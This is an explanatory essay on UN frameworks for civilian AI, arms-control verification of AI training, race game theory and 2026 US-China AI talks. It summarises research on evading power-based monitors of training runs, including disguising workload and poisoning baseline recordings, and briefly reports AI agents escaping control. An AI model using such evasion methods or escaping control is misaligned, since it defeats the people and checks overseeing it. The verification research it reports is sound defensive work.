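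Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said people would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide for itself how humans control AI, and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Russia had taken much the same position on autonomous weapons.

#### What happened to the separation

Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation within the UN between military AI and the problems that civilian AI causes. The Council did not keep to this separation at its September meeting, but it broke no rule, because the clause in resolution 79/325 restricts the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Council has its own mandate. It considered models that private companies had built for civilian customers, because of what someone might do with them or what they might do unsupervised.

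The separation has also done little to win over the United States, which objects to global governance in both military and civilian talks. It matters much more to Russia, which opposes new UN work on military AI but sponsored a civilian resolution of its own. Russia would therefore have more reason to resist the civilian forums if they began to discuss weapons. China may feel the same, since it abstained on autonomous weapons but supported the Panel.

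This leaves no obvious forum for the incident reporting that both Bengio and Altman asked for. The Dialogue could work on a system for reporting civilian incidents but would have to exclude military ones. The Security Council could require states to report both kinds, but any of its five permanent members could veto the requirement.

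## Whether civilian and military AI can be told apart

Governments can easily discuss civilian and military AI in separate forums, but limiting only one is much harder because each government would have to see which kind its rivals were building. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied this problem across 24 weapon technologies and concluded that AI would be among the hardest to control by treaty. Engineers have since proposed ways to check how foreign data centres are used. These methods could eventually show how much computing power a country uses to train AI, but very little about what the resulting model is for.

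### Distinguishability and integration

Almost all technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A rocket, for example, can carry a satellite or a warhead. States have agreed to limit some dual-use technologies but failed to agree on others, and dual use alone does little to explain the difference. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain it instead.

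Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, a government can cheat openly by passing off a weapons plant as a civilian factory. To catch it, its rivals then need more monitoring, through better spying or on-site inspections.

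Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Integration determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Someone inspecting a drone factory for armed drones would also see how fast the country could build other drones in wartime, and might learn how a commercial model's power system works. An inspector at a uranium plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks.

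An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Each side needs more information when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and high integration makes that information more dangerous to share.

| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of uses | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can accept inspections (nuclear technology) |
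| Wide range of uses | Inspections expose too much, but states can limit them or do without (battleships) | "Dead zone": only intrusive inspections would work, and states refuse them (anti-satellite weapons after 1970) |

Verification is harder in the dead zone than in the neighbouring cells because the technology is both hard to recognise as military and used everywhere. States can watch battleships from a distance, and they can let inspectors into nuclear plants. In the dead zone, states can't identify military uses from a distance, and inspectors would learn too much about everything else the technology is used for.

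### The evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since about 1760. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They split technologies that had changed greatly over time into periods, which gave 29 cases, and used a written codebook to rate each case high or low on both variables. They then examined whether states had reached an agreement, how it provided for monitoring, and whether negotiators had worried about cheating or exposed secrets.

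States reached agreements in both cases where military and civilian versions of a technology were easy to tell apart and the technology was narrow in use. Five cases fell in the "dead zone", where the versions were hard to tell apart and the technology was widely used: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. States reached agreements in three of the six cases where the versions were hard to tell apart but the technology was narrow in use. The remaining sixteen technologies were widely used, with military and civilian versions that were easy to tell apart, and states limited many of them, often without any inspections.

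The most persuasive evidence that arms control is easier when military and civilian technology can be told apart comes from rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits on missiles. The change in the rockets was not the only cause, because spy satellites had also improved and the Soviet arsenal had caught up. But in 1971 American intelligence analysts attributed their greater confidence to visible differences between the rockets.

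The study covers only five cases, and motor vehicles are a weak test because governments have rarely wanted to ban them as weapons. The same researchers rated both the technologies and the outcomes, so knowing how a negotiation ended may have influenced their ratings. They don't claim that technology decides the result, since the balance of power and domestic politics also matter.

The main limitation for AI is that it was not one of the 24 technologies tested. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and technologies that only improve other weapons. In their appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as widely used, with civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart, which would put both in the dead zone. But they exclude both from the test because states had little to gain from jointly limiting them. This was a fair choice, since including them would have made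 the theory look stronger than it is. It also means the verdict on AI extends a theory about weapons to a general-purpose technology. And if frontier AI threatens every country, states may have much more to gain from shared limits on it than they had from limits on computer chips.

### Battleships

In the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, the leading naval powers limited the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. Navies and merchants used ships for many purposes, and a foreign inspector in a shipyard would have seen far more than battleships. But governments could recognise a battleship without inspectors, by its armour, its enormous guns and the specialised shipyard needed to build it. The treaties therefore had no inspections, and each government relied on its own intelligence.

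Warships were easier to recognise than to weigh. Being able to recognise them helped governments reach an agreement but did not ensure that they kept it. Japan built heavy cruisers above the agreed limit of 10,000 tons and left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Civilian and military nuclear technology are much harder to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb, and a reactor that burns uranium also produces plutonium. In 1963 American intelligence analysts described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

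Governments nevertheless spread nuclear technology on purpose. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear material for peaceful uses through an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and the United States offered other countries research reactors, fuel and training.

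India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a promise of peaceful use was worth little by itself. Canada had agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes but accepted no international inspections of it. The device India exploded in 1974 contained plutonium made in that reactor. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise.

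Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. The most useful part of this precedent for AI is that inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds and how enriched it is, instead of having to guess what a government intends.

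States could tolerate such close inspection because nuclear technology had a narrow range of uses. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that these officials feared for secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

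Inspections worked only where inspectors could go. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it pursued a weapons programme elsewhere, which investigators discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors did detect a problem in 1992, when plutonium samples did not match the government's declaration, but other governments failed to stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

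The precedent is also limited because the treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept inspections. It shows that powerful states can agree to have others inspected, but it is much weaker evidence that they would open their own facilities.

#### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Critics of Atoms for Peace say that it spread the ability to make weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation in the second half of the twentieth century were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. However, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because such programmes attract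 scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements of many kinds, including help with research and training, while Miller studied programmes to generate electricity. India's plutonium came from a research reactor rather than a power programme. Some governments may also have sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb, which would partly explain the link between assistance and weapons. The critics are probably right that assistance spread the capability, but most countries that received it never built a weapon.

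The UN's development work on AI resembles Atoms for Peace more than the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolution 78/311 encourages states to transfer AI technology for non-military purposes, but it does not require recipient governments to let anyone check how they use it. The lack of checks matters little for a farming chatbot, but it would matter more if states shared frontier models or large computing clusters on the same terms.

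### Anti-satellite weapons and two contrasts

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was harmless.

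Inspections might have helped, but satellites had become essential to armed forces and businesses, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that disclosing information for such inspections could "create an unacceptable risk". Reagan's plans for missile defence also gave his government reasons to avoid limits. Worsening relations offer another explanation for the failure, but they alone cannot explain why the two countries signed treaties on long-range missiles in June 1979 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987 while talks on anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement.

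The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, was easier to agree on because satellites still had few uses and American officials thought US intelligence could tell a Soviet bomb in orbit from a scientific satellite. Governments gave up little by accepting the Antarctic Treaty's duty of peaceful use and its inspections, since they had few military secrets on the ice and no economy there to protect. With AI, they have both military secrets and economic interests to protect.

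### Where AI falls on the grid

AI scores low on every test of distinguishability in the codebook. A data centre that serves an army looks like one that serves a bank. Developers train civilian and military models in similar ways, armed forces rent capacity from commercial cloud companies, and a developer can convert a civilian model to military use by giving a new customer access to it. AI is also spreading through most parts of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect controls on military AI to fail because detecting cheating conflicts with protecting secrets, even once governments understand the technology better.

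Inspecting an AI system's source code would probably not reveal whether it is meant for military use, because a modern model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of trained numbers that engineers cannot simply read. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with one that arose under the 1987 missile treaty. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the treaty banned, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. For neural networks, researchers have no comparable instrument that experts everywhere would trust.

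Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. Rules would then forbid acts whose effects others can see, so nobody would have to inspect models. In 2022, for example, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which other countries can check by tracking debris. The UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, though Russia and China voted against the resolution.

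Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that others can respond only after the damage is done. This is a serious weakness if the harm is a nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic. Many of the rules governments want for military AI also concern behaviour that leaves no visible trace. A bomb crater looks the same whether an officer spent ten minutes checking the target or approved it in two seconds. Rules on behaviour would work best for acts that cause obvious damage, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, although investigators would still have to establish who did it.

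### What inspectors could count

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements avoid the question of purpose and count computing power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would need to confirm that a country's declared projects are what it says they are. They would also have to confirm that it has no undeclared ones, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The report describes six largely independent sources of evidence:

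- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology. The devices need much more work, and until engineers have done it, a determined government could probably get around them.

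#### Finding the chips

AI chips are promising to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and three firms supply the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site.

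Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A data centre a hundredth of that size fits in a shipping container. If a government hid its facilities, outsiders could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

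That leaves room for substantial cheating, though perhaps not at the frontier, where developers use far more chips. Cheating will become easier if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power.

#### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, a site's power use can indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause roughly once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

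They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Varying the amount of work in each step was the most effective, concealing training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model, not a real data centre. The method detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

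Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current a single chip drew during permitted work, such as answering requests, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

The weak point was the set of recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm's threshold. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into these 28 minutes of recordings, the software missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise these recordings very closely.

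### Can inspection protect secrets?

Inspectors could do some of this work today without new devices. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect most technical methods to need years of research, but point out that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. However, the theory of the dead zone predicts that states will reject such access, because the same building may hold commercial models, intelligence work and military programmes.

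Engineers hope to verify how AI chips are used without revealing other information. A secure processor beside each chip could confirm that the chip is running only declared work and report only a yes or no. Unlike a shipyard inspector, who inevitably sees other ships, software can examine a file and report one fact about it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If they work, they would weaken the link between integration and disclosure on which the theory depends.

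Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, doubts that this will settle the matter. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley points out that even a series of bare reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are, particularly when a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Better AI helps the rival draw such inferences. A government that fears this will release less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country will then demand more access.

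During the test-ban talks of 1963, seismologists could not always tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley reads both figures as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. AI negotiators would face the same choice, because no instrument can determine how large an undetected training run is tolerable.

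He still thinks monitoring large training runs is worth attempting, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a visible industrial site. He gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to declare training runs above a certain size, without capping them. That seems more achievable than a cap, since it would reduce surprises without requiring either country to stop.

### Could inspectors see what a model is for?

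Counting chips or training runs cannot separate military from civilian AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where highly enriched uranium is itself evidence of a weapons programme. Inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden computation. Power sensors can suggest whether chips are training a model or answering requests, but a model does the same kind of work whether it summarises hospital records or drone footage.

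Training data might reveal more about whether a model is meant for military use. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the use of data about weapons. They add that small-scale AI, which their methods do not necessarily cover, may often be enough for narrow military tasks. An army could also get around the limit by taking a general-purpose model, which learns to interpret images and write software from ordinary data, and adapting it with a little extra training or just a set of instructions. Inspectors could check all the original data and find nothing military in it.

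The requests that users send to a model and the answers they receive would be the clearest evidence of what it is used for. Secure chips could in principle let agreed software search these for forbidden uses. A company might accept this under strict conditions, but it is hard to imagine an army agreeing, because it would be exposing its targets and plans to a system that its enemy had helped design.

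Another possibility is to put the checks inside weapons. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider secure processors that could prove, for example, that a drone needs human approval before it attacks. They call the idea speculative. It would require translating the promise into a rule that a machine can check, and stopping the owner from swapping the processor for an unrestricted one when war begins. Designing civilian chips to block military uses would also be hard, because a chip can hardly detect that it is flying a drone, let alone "whether it is dropping packages or bombs".

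Vaynman and Volpe are therefore probably right about agreements that single out military AI, but too pessimistic about limits on large-scale training. A cap on training would apply to every developer, so inspectors would not have to know what a model was for. But it would restrict medical research and commercial products along with weapons, which is the dilemma that dual-use technology creates.

A cap also needs to cover armed forces. If an agreement applied only to civilian AI, inspectors would have no right to enter a military data centre. A government could then move a forbidden training run there and still declare every civilian site truthfully.

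## Whether a non-military framework can restrain competition between major powers

A government could evade a limit on civilian AI by moving its training runs to a military site, but so far the UN has set no limit for anyone to evade. For a non-military framework to restrain the United States and China through its own rules, five premises would all have to be true:

1. Both powers accept the framework.
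2. It requires something of them.
3. What it requires affects the things they compete for, such as chips, models, markets and partners.
4. Others would notice a breach.
5. A breach would cost the government responsible more than it gained.

Restraint here means that a government gives up something that would help it get ahead, such as a larger training run or a new export ban.

### Acceptance and obligation

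China accepts the UN's work on civilian AI, while the United States largely rejects it. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed strong rules to control the technology and would not allow them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

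American acceptance would make little difference at present, because the framework requires almost nothing of governments. Resolution 79/325 does not require the United States or China to cancel training runs, open data centres to visitors or license chips. China's support is therefore weak evidence that it would accept real limits. In the talks on autonomous weapons, which came closer to imposing limits, China argued for a narrow definition of those weapons and abstained on the General Assembly's resolution.

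It would be hard for negotiators to impose duties and also get the major powers to join. Each added duty would give a major power another reason to stay out, and the United States objects even to a version without duties.

### Chips, models and partners

The exclusion of military uses does not explain why the UN framework does not address this competition. Companies design the chips, train the models and sell the services that the two countries compete over, so a UN text on civilian AI could cover all three. It might even restrain both countries considerably, since private developers train most frontier models.

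Governments have chosen to keep these subjects out, and Washington has done the same in its talks with Beijing. In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that talks on AI excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other subject.

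Two months later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

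The rule could slow Chinese developers a good deal. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few because it wanted to build its own chips.

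China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model abroad, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

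That exemption lets China keep offering open models to developing countries while it holds back unpublished technology. The controls are hard to reconcile with the encouragement of technology transfer in resolution 78/311, which China led. But the Assembly asked only for transfers on terms that both sides accept, so China can restrict its exports without departing from the resolution.

The two countries also compete for partners. China offers developing countries cooperation through WAICO. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad, with government support for financing. A country that builds its public services on one supplier's technology will find it expensive to switch, so both powers want to be the first supplier. A development-oriented framework does little to restrain this competition,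 because either power can present its sales as capacity building.

Both governments have tightened their controls since the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue. They might have tightened them further without the UN's work, though nobody can check this. But there is no apparent case of either government softening a measure because of that work.

### Detection and penalties

Inspectors would struggle to enforce a rule limited to civilian AI, because civilian and military systems look alike. The UN could not easily punish a breach either, since the United States and China can each veto Security Council action.

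China and the United States can punish each other, though. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. This cut the supply to the United States, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments then agreed a truce, which they extended for two months in September 2026. In November they agreed to keep it beyond its new expiry date in January, BigGo Finance reports.

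The truce is an example of restraint between these rivals that does not depend on the UN. Each government holds back a measure because it expects the other to retaliate. An AI agreement could rely on the same threat, but only if both governments agreed on what counts as a breach and could detect one. Training runs are harder to count than tariffs and shipments.

### A two-player example

A simple game shows how these premises fit together. Two rival powers each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the government choosing, and both governments face the same numbers.

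| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both governments, and restraining alone is the worst. Each government's decision therefore depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival restraining. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival also restrains and 0 if the rival races, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if the rival also races, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain will race, even though both would do better by restraining.

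Now suppose racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the leader would win most of the world market. Racing then has an expected value of 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p expected from restraint for any probability p. Even a government that was certain of its rival's restraint would race, so building trust would not stop it.

A clause that limits an agreement to non-military AI changes none of these numbers. Penalties, inspections and better information could change them.

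| Situation | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | More than 2/3 |
| Racing alone pays 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Racing alone pays 5, less a penalty of 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | More than 2/3 |
| Racing alone pays 5, but inspectors expose it halfway through | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | More than 2/3 |
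| Original numbers, but any race risks an accident that costs both sides 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | More than 1/2 |

In the row with inspectors, the power that cheats races alone for half the period and then faces a rival that races too, so it gets 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. The other power gets 1, the average of 0 and 2. Inspection helps even without a formal penalty, because it shortens the time in which cheating gives an advantage.

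The last row shows the effect of better information. If scientists convince both governments that racing is dangerous, each expects to gain less from a race, even though the danger itself is unchanged. The figure for restraint alone falls too, because the accident also hurts a country that stayed out of the race. Even so, the required confidence drops from two-thirds to a half.

Real governments do not publish such numbers, and the two sides may value the outcomes differently. If only one of them believes that racing alone has a payoff of 5, it will race, and the other will race in response.

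### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Game theorists call the original version of this example a trust dilemma, because each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other. The version in which racing alone yields 5 is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) would be a trust dilemma.

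Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete. Such a large advantage would also require very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn to control the system. If the developer did control it, the few people in charge could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

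Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a government should choose restraint if it thinks there is a greater than one in nine chance that its rival will too. That supports their conclusion that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

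In another, much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman treat a Chinese lead and a loss of control as equally bad, so the United States races, preferring a 10 per cent risk of disaster to a 20 per cent risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same. The confidence a government needs can therefore range from about 11 to 90 per cent, depending mostly on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

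Katzke and Futerman also say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This holds only if the other payoffs stay the same, because the gain from racing while a partner restrains matters as much as the size of the shared benefit. If the payoffs were 10 for mutual restraint and 9 for racing alone, with mutual racing still at 2 and restraining alone still at 0, a government would again need two-thirds confidence, although the gap would have grown from 2 to 8.

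Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. They are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence because a project to build it would need enormous, visible data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. The claim about the economy looks weak in 2026, because the companies closest to building such a system sell frontier models to banks and hospitals, and that income helps pay for the next training run. Katzke and Futerman also concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

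*The Manhattan Trap* bases much of its case for restraint on war, nuclear deterrence and national survival. Without these, major powers compete mainly for markets and influence. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because leading alone is attractive and each power could survive falling behind. A civilian framework therefore leaves out much of what would make restraint rational for both sides. The exception is the risk of losing control of AI, which can begin in a private company and which a civilian panel can study.

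### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments have pursued their own talks outside the UN. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI. On 20 September, Bessent and Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, where Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc reports that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. One aim was a common understanding of major risks such as AI agents that escape control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped control two months earlier.

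On a state visit to Washington that week, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reports.

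*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government used "AI" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term, but Xinhua did not adopt it in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

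A more important gap was that the White House did not define what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would tell the other. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a source close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to work on specifics in November (华尔街见闻, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

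The commentary suggested that negotiators agree what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report. The last of these would add a consequence for breaking a promise, which the official announcements lacked. The commentary was not a formal Chinese proposal, but state-linked media do not usually publish such ideas against the government's wishes.

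Bessent described more modest plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two countries would share methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

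In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what they would be. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). If both governments mean it, the promise is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. It also covers military uses, which the UN's civilian framework leaves out.

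It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue planned for November. In the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, the law professor Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for that month. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the White House may count that as the exchange it had promised. But AsiaOne and BigGo Finance describe a conversation between leaders, and neither gives any sign that officials settled the definitions they had postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

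#### Why two countries, and what they promised

A bilateral deal suits the United States, which wants to discuss AI's dangers without accepting a global regulator. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that the United States was "committed to diplomacy and dialogue on super intelligence" but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan reports. Such a deal is also practical because the two countries have most of the computing power that the UN Panel counted.

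Bilateral talks can also combine subjects that the UN separates. The September package covered tariffs, coal and rare earths as well as AI and military communications, so a government could give way on one subject to gain on another. Delegates at the Geneva Dialogue could not offer tariff concessions. Secrecy probably helps too, because a government that admits it has lost control of a model reveals a weakness. It is hard to admit this even to one rival, let alone to 192 other governments.

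The published terms set no threshold for an alert, no deadline and no penalty, and either government can decide that an event was not an incident. Such a channel hardly changes what a country gains by racing, but it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable even if the race continued.

Hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years. A hotline is also useless if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

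Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He says an idea that has become American policy stands in the way, presumably the belief that a country must give up regulation to win the race. The September agreement also doesn't oblige either government to warn other countries.

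### Indirect effects

The UN framework could still influence the two powers without binding them. Such effects are plausible but hard to prove, so it helps to ask what evidence would show each one.

#### Shared scientific assessment

The Panel could persuade the American and Chinese governments that racing is more dangerous than they thought. There would be good evidence of this if a government delayed a model or required a new test and cited the Panel's findings as a reason. Another sign would be American and Chinese officials using the Panel's description of an incident in their own bilateral channel.

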